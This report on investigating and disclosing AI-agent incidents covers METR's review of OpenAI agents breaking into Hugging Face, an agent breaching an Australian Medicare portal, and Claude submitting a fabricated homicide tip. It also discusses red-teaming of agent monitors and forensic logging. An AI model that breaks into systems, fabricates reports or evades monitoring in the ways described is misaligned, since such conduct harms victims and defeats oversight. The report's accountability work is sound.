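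The investigators filled some of the gaps by talking with OpenAI staff, particularly about how the company had assembled the transcripts. They generally mark what they learned this way with phrases such as "OpenAI stated", so readers can distinguish it from what the investigators checked. They wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and the company sent it to their outside accounts the next morning, along with supporting material they had collected.

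METR does not accept payment from companies for independent assessments, but its policy allows free computing credits. The $400,000 worth used at OpenAI is about $67,000 per day on site. Credits create less of a conflict of interest than fees, because investigators cannot spend them on salaries. But an investigation of this size depends on them, and the company under investigation decides whether to renew them.

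### Redaction

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure what the original meant. One paraphrase covers the moment when an agent realised it could see traces of other agents in the package store, a realisation that led to everything that followed.

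Paraphrasing makes an agent's motives harder to judge, because readers need its exact words to tell whether it was excited, reluctant or making excuses. When an excerpt is paraphrased, the public also sees only a person's rewording of a passage that an AI model probably selected.

OpenAI removed other details, including the method for estimating how long each reset lasted, so outsiders cannot recalculate the share of activity lost to resets. The investigators left out some of OpenAI's search terms because they named other companies that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. This protects those companies but makes the search harder to repeat.

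The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR had used almost the same wording in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a statement is useful because it lets readers know when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence. For example, one note in the Hugging Face report marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

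However, the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which were limited to the seven questions. It also does not cover edits that the investigators agreed to make. OpenAI commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators revised the text in response. Readers cannot tell how much milder or sharper the earlier versions were.

### How independent the investigation was

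Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates, narrowed the questions and kept the power to remove text, then received praise for allowing an independent review. Some refused to call the review independent, pointing out that OpenAI could stop providing credits or invite no one next time if it disliked the result.

Wijk and colleagues stress that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data than they had at first. They concede part of the criticism, saying they knew while drafting and negotiating redactions that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They still stand by their substantive claims and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

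OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for the cap on excerpts and for some redactions, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing what OpenAI removed. It also argued that fuller records would take too long. That argument now looks weaker, because less than two weeks later OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts, although this set was narrower than the one the investigators had originally proposed.

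The concession about judgement calls is a reason for caution about the report's tone and emphasis more than its facts. The investigators published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including that tool calls had been altered, which OpenAI's own report seems to contradict. They also had some leverage, since OpenAI collected more transcripts after they warned in a draft that most of the attack might be missing from the records. A right to publish what is missing can therefore be valuable to investigators who cannot demand the records.

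Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdict. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, gives three reasons:

- Other companies can learn enough detail to try the same safety measures.
- Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast development, can form their own views.
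- Readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

Cotra acknowledges that the Hugging Face report describes its methods without giving the prompts or code, but thinks a careful reader can interpret its findings about as well as the investigators can. That is plausible for the evidence in the report, but less so for the evidence they left out, because nobody outside can search the transcripts for counterexamples.

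A second exercise at OpenAI made the opposite trade-off between access and publication. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They had access to the company's internal codebase, its documentation and the monitors' prompts, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities. Their main product was a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff, and their public account followed more than two months later.

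Both arrangements suit their purposes. Publishing a detailed list of ways to evade a monitor would help attackers, and the staff who can fix the monitor need the list most. After an attack on another company, the victim and the public also deserve an explanation, so a private report would not be enough.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were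 limited, not because of the company's safeguards.

Anthropic's written terms were stricter than OpenAI's because Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. But the public might never learn of a vetoed review, so it is impossible to tell from published reviews how often companies use a veto.

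METR had much wider access in a second review, and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private versions again differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the figure was to the threshold.

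Anthropic has since changed its terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to that of employees. The company said it cannot publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the details. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

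That last right would have helped readers of the Hugging Face report. They know that OpenAI cited intellectual property, but not whether the investigators found that reason convincing in each case. The wider access may also help with incident investigations. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four cases in which Claude got into outside systems.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the idea a month before the company published these terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and that its people are too close to those they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that many METR staff would have to step aside under the standards for financial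 auditors. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from holding its equity or depending on it financially, but friendships are harder to regulate. The new terms are an improvement because they remove the veto, but they give METR no means of staying if Anthropic wants it to leave.

### Investigators with legal powers

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the examiners' daily access well but their authority poorly, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, is a closer model for incidents.

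| | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR's team at Anthropic | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an investigation | OpenAI invited the investigators | Anthropic invited the team | The board, under federal law |
| Access to records | On request | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | The board can inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Company's control over the text | Could remove non-public information | Can remove information in preset categories | Can comment but cannot block publication |
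| Can the company end access? | Yes | Yes | No |

The board still relies on the companies involved. An aircraft manufacturer usually sends engineers to help establish the facts, much as OpenAI's researchers helped Wijk and colleagues, but the board writes the analysis. It can publish trade secrets when public safety requires it, normally after hearing the company's objections. US law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions. Even with its legal powers, the board commonly takes a year or more to publish a final report, compared with the 44 days between the end of the Hugging Face attack and the reports of 26 August.

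The best-known proposals of 2026 would not create such a body. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company commit to hosting embedded evaluators who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both rely on companies' commitments, and neither would have given Wijk and colleagues a way to demand the transcripts from after 13 July.

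One critic of OpenAI's terms proposed a law that would force companies to accept an outside investigation of any incident above a set level of severity. A threshold based on proven damage might have excluded the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents reached only five customer datasets. That attack would have met a threshold based on unauthorised access, but so would many minor cases, such as some of those Anthropic disclosed in October. An investigating body would probably need discretion to pick the serious cases, and enough early access to recognise them.

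## Reporting before the investigation is finished

The fullest accounts of the Hugging Face attack came out 44 days after it ended. Incident reporting laws typically give a company between one and fifteen days to send a first report, so a company that meets its deadline usually describes events it does not yet understand. Most of these laws allow for this by requiring an early notice that something has happened and letting the company add the explanation later.

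### Deadlines and what starts them

| Rule | First report due | What starts the clock | Who receives it | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger) | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | State emergency office (police or another authority if danger is imminent) | Developer may amend its report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Learning of a critical safety incident, or of facts that make one reasonable to believe | State government | Not covered here |
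| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) | Becoming aware of a serious incident | National regulator | First report may be incomplete |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 for a serious cyberattack) | Becoming aware that the model was involved | EU AI Office | At least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
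| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | Data protection authority | In phases |
| EU network security law (NIS2) | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Becoming aware of a significant incident | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Final report a month after the fuller notice |
| US securities rules (Form 8-K) | Four business days | Deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors | The public | Amended filing when missing facts become available |

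Several of these rules have changed or may change soon. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026, before it took effect, to bring it closer to California's law, but kept the 72-hour deadline. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will have little effect before then. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which is voluntary, though OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches.

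When each of the seven reporting deadlines starts depends on what the company knows. Transcripts can stay unread on its servers for months without triggering any deadline, so a developer that never searches its old runs may never have to report what is in them. European data protection regulators have partly closed this gap by expecting organisations to investigate the first signs of a breach promptly. They consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised.

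Many AI-run intrusions would not trigger a reporting deadline. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a company's server and copies files may meet none of these conditions.

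If a developer's agent breaks into an organisation's systems, the rules also do not clearly require the developer to tell that organisation. GDPR and NIS2 mainly bind the organisation whose data or systems were affected, while under the AI rules the developer reports to a government office.

The deadlines are still useful for comparison. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July, six days before Wijk and colleagues began work. A 15-day report would have been due on 4 August, when they still lacked most of the relevant transcripts. Either report could have named the victim and some of the models, but it could not have given a reliable number of agents or explained why the agents attacked.

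### How the Hugging Face account changed

On 16 July Hugging Face blamed the intrusion on "an autonomous AI agent system" but did not know which model the system used. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, and on 26 August Wijk and colleagues reported about 700 attacking agents.

| Early statement | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Agents ran the attack from start to finish (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Held |
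| They seemed to use software built for security research (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Close, since OpenAI was running a security test |
| The model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Fell |
| The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Incomplete, since OpenAI later reported that agents had also downloaded four private code repositories |
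| There was no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Neither company has since reported any |
| The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" one (OpenAI, 21 July) | Held, but OpenAI later called the second an internal prototype |
| One or two agents attacked (general belief in July) | Fell, to about 700 |
| The agents were looking for the test's answers (Hugging Face, 27 July) | Partly held, since most also wanted to learn about the scorer |

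Hugging Face was right, or at worst incomplete, about what had happened on its own systems, because it had the logs. Its wrong claims were about the model and the number of agents, and OpenAI had the best evidence on both. A company writing an early notice can decide which statements need a caveat by checking whether it holds the best evidence for them.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had believed only one or two agents were involved, and that OpenAI called the new figure of roughly 700 accurate. Hugging Face's first notice had described a swarm of temporary machines, but it also used singular words such as "the actor", as did much of the later coverage.

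The same notice gave two figures, "more than 17,000 recorded events" and "tens of thousands of automated actions". The first proved accurate, but the company did not explain the source of the higher one. It may have been an estimate that included actions missing from the log. If it was, the company should have told readers.

One error affected a bystander, the cloud computing company Modal Labs. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts that reports on 28 July described OpenAI's agents getting into Modal's systems. The next day Hugging Face clarified that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The agents had used an unsecured service that one of Modal's customers was running there. Forlini writes that Hugging Face "quietly updated" its post, and readers of the earlier version could easily have missed the change. A dated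 correction at the top of the page would have been fairer to Modal.

On 28 July OpenAI also reported that its models had broken into four accounts on four public services, and that it had "not identified" other activity as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. That wording left room for later findings, and about two weeks later OpenAI's security team had documented a break-in at an Australian government agency.

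### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

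OpenAI presumably had the transcript from the first day, but its staff found the breach only when they searched past runs after the Hugging Face attack. The security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

The total delay from the breach to the email was 83 days in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, then at least 29 more to tell the victim. News reports put the delay at 84 days because they counted from the American date of the breach (18 June) to the Australian date of the email.

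The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

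OpenAI's wording may have added to the delay. The company wrote about a "security vulnerability", which the agency's security chief passed on to colleagues as "a potential vulnerability". A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody might use, but an agent had already used this one. A message headed "our agent broke into your server on 19 June", sent to a named official, would probably have moved faster.

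OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach.

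The account was still incomplete after the extra 29 days. OpenAI's email concerned one portal. By the end of September, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed four agencies, and in early October OpenAI gave notice of a sixth government site.

### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

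In *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, Mitchell (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic found the tip more than two months later. The company told the police about it on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
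|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer understands | By 12 August | After 18 September |
| Developer tells the victim | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to understand | At most 54 days | More than 62 days |
| Time from understanding to notice | At least 29 days | Less than 19 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The total delays are almost the same, but their causes differ. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it found the tip, and it could have shortened that part only by searching sooner. OpenAI could have cut its delay by more than a third by sending the email on the day it documented the breach. It had been much quicker in July, when it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it.

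Anthropic and the Philadelphia police also judged the harm differently. Anthropic described the effect of this case and its other October cases as minimal. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Anthropic was right about the outcome, but only because a spam filter stopped the tip. Anthropic could not have known this before it contacted the police, because only the police website's records could show that the tip had gone no further.

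### What a first report can contain

A first report can be short if it separates what the investigators know from what they have not examined, gives their confidence in each finding and sets a date for the next update. OpenAI could probably have sent one in mid-August. The notice below is invented, but its description of the breach follows OpenAI's September email.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | On 19 June, Australian time, one of our test agents ran commands on your Medicare statistics server without permission |
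| Confidence | Almost certain, because the transcript contains the commands and your server's replies |
| Effects | The agent read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file; we have read this entire transcript and found no patient records in it |
| Not examined | Most of our other runs from June; your server's logs; whether anybody else has used the same flaw |
| What you can do now | Save all logs from 18 June onwards, close the flaw and look for the test file |
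| Next update | 20 August, even if we have found nothing new |
| Contact | A named engineer with a telephone number that somebody answers at night |

The "Not examined" entry shows the recipient where to look, including in records that only the recipient holds. The fixed date matters because people may otherwise take silence for good news. The EU code allows up to four weeks between updates, which is a long wait while an intruder may still have access. Daily or weekly updates make more sense at first, each with a list of what has changed since the last.

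Words for probability need fixed meanings because readers interpret them differently. US intelligence agencies use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. They also distinguish probability from confidence in the evidence, and under their standard analysts should not combine the two in one sentence. The two often differ early in an investigation. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face could have thought it likely that the attack ran on a commercial or open-weight model while having little evidence for either.

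### "No evidence of" and "evidence of no"

Investigators can truthfully report "we found no evidence of tampering" even if nobody looked very hard, but "we have evidence that there was no tampering" also implies that the search would probably have found any.

On 16 July, Hugging Face made two kinds of statement in one sentence: it had "no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets, and its published software packages and the images its machines start from were "verified clean". The second phrase implies that someone checked the files themselves, for instance by comparing them with trusted copies.

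OpenAI's email to Services Australia used the weaker form, saying its review had found "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up lasting access. For the run in question, this was probably better evidence than it sounds, because the transcript would contain nearly everything the server sent back to the agent, and one person could read the relevant part in full. But this finding could not rule out similar behaviour in other runs or an intrusion by someone else through the same flaw.

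In September, Anthropic stated that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence" of its actions in four earlier incidents in which it had broken into outside systems. This stronger wording was reasonable because the incidents involved only seven runs, and investigators could examine each one closely. "Never" would have been much harder to defend for the 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

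A negative finding is also easy to read too broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Three days later it disclosed cases involving US agencies. The two statements are consistent, but anyone who took the first as a general all-clear would have been wrong.

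A more useful sentence names the records, the method and the gaps. "We searched all runs from June for Australian government addresses, found six sites, and could not search 2% of runs because their logs were missing" is clumsier than "we found no evidence of further access". It also lets the recipient judge how much reassurance to take from it. (The figures are invented.)

### Notifying early or late

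Waiting has advantages. A developer that reports every suspicious transcript will send many false alarms, and each one takes the recipient time to check. Services Australia needed about four days, including a weekend, to confirm a real flaw. Early public statements can also harm people who did nothing wrong, as Modal found, and the first version tends to keep circulating after its author has corrected it.

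Anthropic's disclosures in July show that a fast report can be incomplete. According to a follow-up letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office, on behalf of members of Congress, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later, Anthropic reported three incidents but missed a fourth. Still, waiting for the fuller report of 9 September would have delayed disclosure of those three by 41 days.

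There is a stronger case for telling the victim early than for publishing early. The victim can close the security hole, replace stolen credentials and save its logs before they are deleted. If a server deleted its logs after 60 days, a notice about the Medicare breach on 12 August would have arrived six days before the deletion, while the notice on 10 September would have arrived more than three weeks after it. Victims may also hold evidence that the developer lacks, as Hugging Face did.

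A private warning also avoids most of the drawbacks of reporting quickly. If it proves wrong, a few security staff lose some hours, but no company is wrongly named in the press. The main exception is when people directed the agents and might learn of the warning, but even in the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic notified affected organisations during its ten-day investigation.

A developer can wait to publish until its main findings are fairly stable, but it does not fully control the date. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune, and by then unnamed employees had known about the activity for weeks. Officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. A developer and a victim can avoid some of these problems by agreeing, when they first speak, on a publication date and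 on what each will say if the story leaks sooner.

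## Budgeting and preparing for an investigation

A company can report sooner if it has already arranged the money, records and people an investigation needs. The Hugging Face case is a useful guide to the cost because the outside investigators published how much computing they used.

### What the outside investigation cost

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts. They probably spent more than half of this on the twelve classifier sweeps. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). If the transcripts held 3.9 billion tokens and the model wrote one token for every twenty it read, each sweep cost about $19,500 and all twelve cost $234,000. The rest would have paid for work such as tracing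 messages to their authors, dating actions and analysing the smaller sets of transcripts on the first two visits.

The investigators' own time cost much less. Three people spent six days on site and up to nine more days writing, for a total of at most 45 person-days. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to at most $36,000. OpenAI did not pay their wages.

OpenAI has not published its labour cost, which was probably the largest expense. Its staff assembled three sets of transcripts, repeated the tracing test and reviewed several drafts. OpenAI says the response involved the whole company, with regular reports to executives and help from outside lawyers and CrowdStrike. If just 20 employees worked on it full time from 20 July to 26 August, their time would have cost about $448,000 at the same hourly rate.

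The increase in the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute mattered because the limit determines how quickly a budget can be used. At $4 per million tokens, reading at the lower limit costs at most $160 a minute, so spending $400,000 would take almost 42 hours of continuous reading. At the higher limit it would take just over four hours. The investigators had the nearly complete set of transcripts for only two days, so under the lower limit they would have run out of time before using all their credits.

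Investigators can calculate the rate limit to request by multiplying the number of tokens by the number of passes and dividing by the minutes available. For example, twelve passes over 3.9 billion tokens in an eight-hour day require about 98 million tokens a minute.

### A cost formula

The cost of reading and checking the records is roughly:

cost = *T* × *n* × *p* + *h* × *w*

Here *T* is the length of the records in millions of tokens, *n* is the number of passes, *p* is the price per million tokens, *h* is the hours people spend checking, and *w* is their hourly wage.

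Willison lists GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model writes one token for every twenty it reads, *p* is $2.50. The more capable GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so *p* is $10.

The table applies the formula to a small firm with a log as long as Hugging Face's, and to a large developer with as many transcripts as OpenAI supplied. The hours and wages are assumptions.

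| | Small firm | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of records | 18 million tokens | 3.9 billion tokens |
| Passes | 10 | 12 |
| Computing with GPT-6.2 Sol | $450 | $117,000 |
| Checking | 80 hours, $8,000 | 250 hours, $25,000 |
| Total | $8,450 | $142,000 |
| Total with GPT-6.2 Astra | $9,800 | $493,000 |

The small firm should use the best model it can get. Astra adds $1,350 to its bill, and the firm recovers that if the better analysis saves 14 hours of checking. Astra adds $351,000 to the large developer's bill, so the developer should run the sweeps with Sol and have Astra review the text Sol marks. If Sol marks 2% of the text, one Astra review costs about $780.

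Providers also charge less for text that a model has just read. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison page, lists repeated input at $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. An investigator can get this discount by asking all twelve questions about one stretch of transcript before moving to the next. The developer's bill for reading would then fall from $93,600 to about $12,100, although the model's answers would still cost $23,400. This requires having all twelve questions ready at the start, and Wijk and colleagues thought of four of theirs only on the last visit.

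Searching every past run is far more expensive. Anthropic's search for earlier incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each averaged 100,000 tokens, one pass with a model would cost $120 million at Sol's public price. Reviewing only the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler first search selected would cost $2.3 million. A developer pays less than the public price to run its own model, but the ratio between the two costs would be the same.

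The formula leaves out the cost of lawyers, lost business, notifying customers and rebuilding systems. For a small firm, any one of these could easily exceed $8,450.

### The cost of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, at a median computing cost of $168. The fastest of its 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had planted a way in.

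The $400,000 that Wijk and colleagues used would pay for about 2,400 such attacks, but this comparison exaggerates the difference in cost between investigating and attacking. Their investigation covered about 1,300 agents over several days, and it had to explain the agents' motives as well as their actions. The $168 covers one agent's run against a network with no active defenders. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and a set-up error gave the model extra access. A real attacker would also have to choose a target, get past the safeguards or find another model, and pay for failed attempts.

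Comparing one attack with the investigation of one transcript is fairer. At current prices, twelve machine passes over 3 million tokens cost $90, which is less than the attack, but 47 minutes of human checking brings the total to $168. Longer records cost more to read. AISI has let models use up to 100 million tokens in earlier simulated attacks, and one pass over that much text would cost $250. However, an agent's token count includes text that it rereads many times, so the record it leaves is usually much shorter.

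Falling prices make attacks and machine reading cheaper, but they don't reduce the wages of the people who check the results. An attacker can start 2,400 runs without reading any of them, but if investigators spent one hour checking each, the work would take one person more than a year. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has responded to the AISI result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

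### Records that make investigations cheaper

Good records can spare investigators some of the most laborious work. Wijk and colleagues' transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so they had to build a method for estimating the times, which they revised on their last visit. If each of the 1,300 agents took 5,000 actions, recording the time of every action would take 52 megabytes, at eight bytes per timestamp.

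Investigators also save time if every agent has its own identity. OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for its package store, so a log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. It removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July. With a separate credential for each run, an investigator can look up which run posted a message instead of having a model search more than a thousand transcripts. Agents can steal credentials, though, so a gateway outside their control should also label each request with its run number.

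Outside a test environment, one agent may use many identities. *Forensic Debt*, an essay by a former incident investigator, describes agents acting through access keys, service accounts and login tokens at several companies at once. The essay defines forensic debt as the gap between what a company's agents can do and what the company can later prove they did. The gap widens whenever staff give an agent a new tool without adding a way to record its use. A company can start closing this gap by keeping a register that links every credential to an agent and a responsible person.

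To stop agents from changing old records, a company can send them to a separate service that accepts new entries but does not allow edits. A hash chain makes any later change visible. The service calculates a short code *h*ᵢ for each entry *e*ᵢ from the entry and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If somebody alters entry 500 in the log, its code and every later code will no longer match. If the company also sends the latest code to someone outside the company each day, its own administrators cannot rewrite older entries without being detected.

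Log retention periods need to allow for late discovery. Anthropic found one of its incidents in August, though it happened in January. The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would have been too short in that case. For agents with internet access, a year would be safer.

A common format lets investigators search several companies' records with the same software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published standard names for the details of model calls and tool calls. By default, its conventions leave out prompts and answers to protect privacy. A company that keeps this default may have the name and time of every tool call but none of the agent's reasoning.

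Recent work also points to gaps that a common format would not fill. In 2026 experiments by Yun and colleagues, a model guessed at sources when a table of labels was missing, which suggests giving each record a permanent number and storing the links between records. *Forensic Debt* observes that OWASP, a security group, lists ten ways agents fail but gives no method for investigating them.

### Storage, privacy and secrecy

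Text is cheap to store. At four bytes per token, the 3.9 billion tokens of transcripts would fill about 16 gigabytes, which would cost 31 cents a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Even Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, at the assumed length of 100,000 tokens each, would cost only about $46,000 a year. Copies of whole machines are much larger, so it makes sense to keep them only after an alert.

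Privacy is a better reason to delete records. Transcripts can contain customers' messages, medical details and working passwords, and anyone who breaks into the archive can steal them all. European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the time, agent, tool and target of each action for a year or more, while encrypting each run's full transcript and deleting it sooner unless an alert concerns that run. The drawback is that if an incident is discovered after the transcripts are deleted, investigators will know what the agent did but won't have its reasoning.

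Developers also want to keep chains of thought secret because they can reveal training methods. A developer that stores actions separately from reasoning can give a victim a complete list of actions on the first day and negotiate access to the reasoning later.

### Questions to answer beforehand

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face held a debrief at which security leaders raised about 90 questions. SANS used the debrief to write nine questions for other companies. SANS sells training and matches each area of weakness to its courses, so it has an interest in readers finding weaknesses. But a company can answer the nine questions without buying anything. The table shortens them and adds a test for each.

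| Subject | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Would a slow attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday alert anyone within an hour? | Stage one without warning |
| Investigation | How long would it take to turn a flood of evidence into one reliable timeline? | Time two analysts on a saved case |
| Identity | What has a randomly chosen service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Pick one and start a clock |
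| Credentials | How long does it take to replace every credential? | Replace all those in one department |
| Model access | Could you change models during an incident without a purchasing process? | Block the usual provider during a drill |
| Agents' privileges | Do the limits on your agents hold? | Ask a tester to get past them |
| Integrity | Can you prove that nobody altered your files? | Alter one and see whether anyone notices |
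| Suppliers | Does your plan cover a break-in caused by a supplier's test? | Ring the supplier's emergency contact at night |
| Practice | Have you rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week? | Do so |

SANS also claims that AI attackers gain higher privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people. The figure comes from its own analysis of other organisations' research and deserves more caution than the questions.

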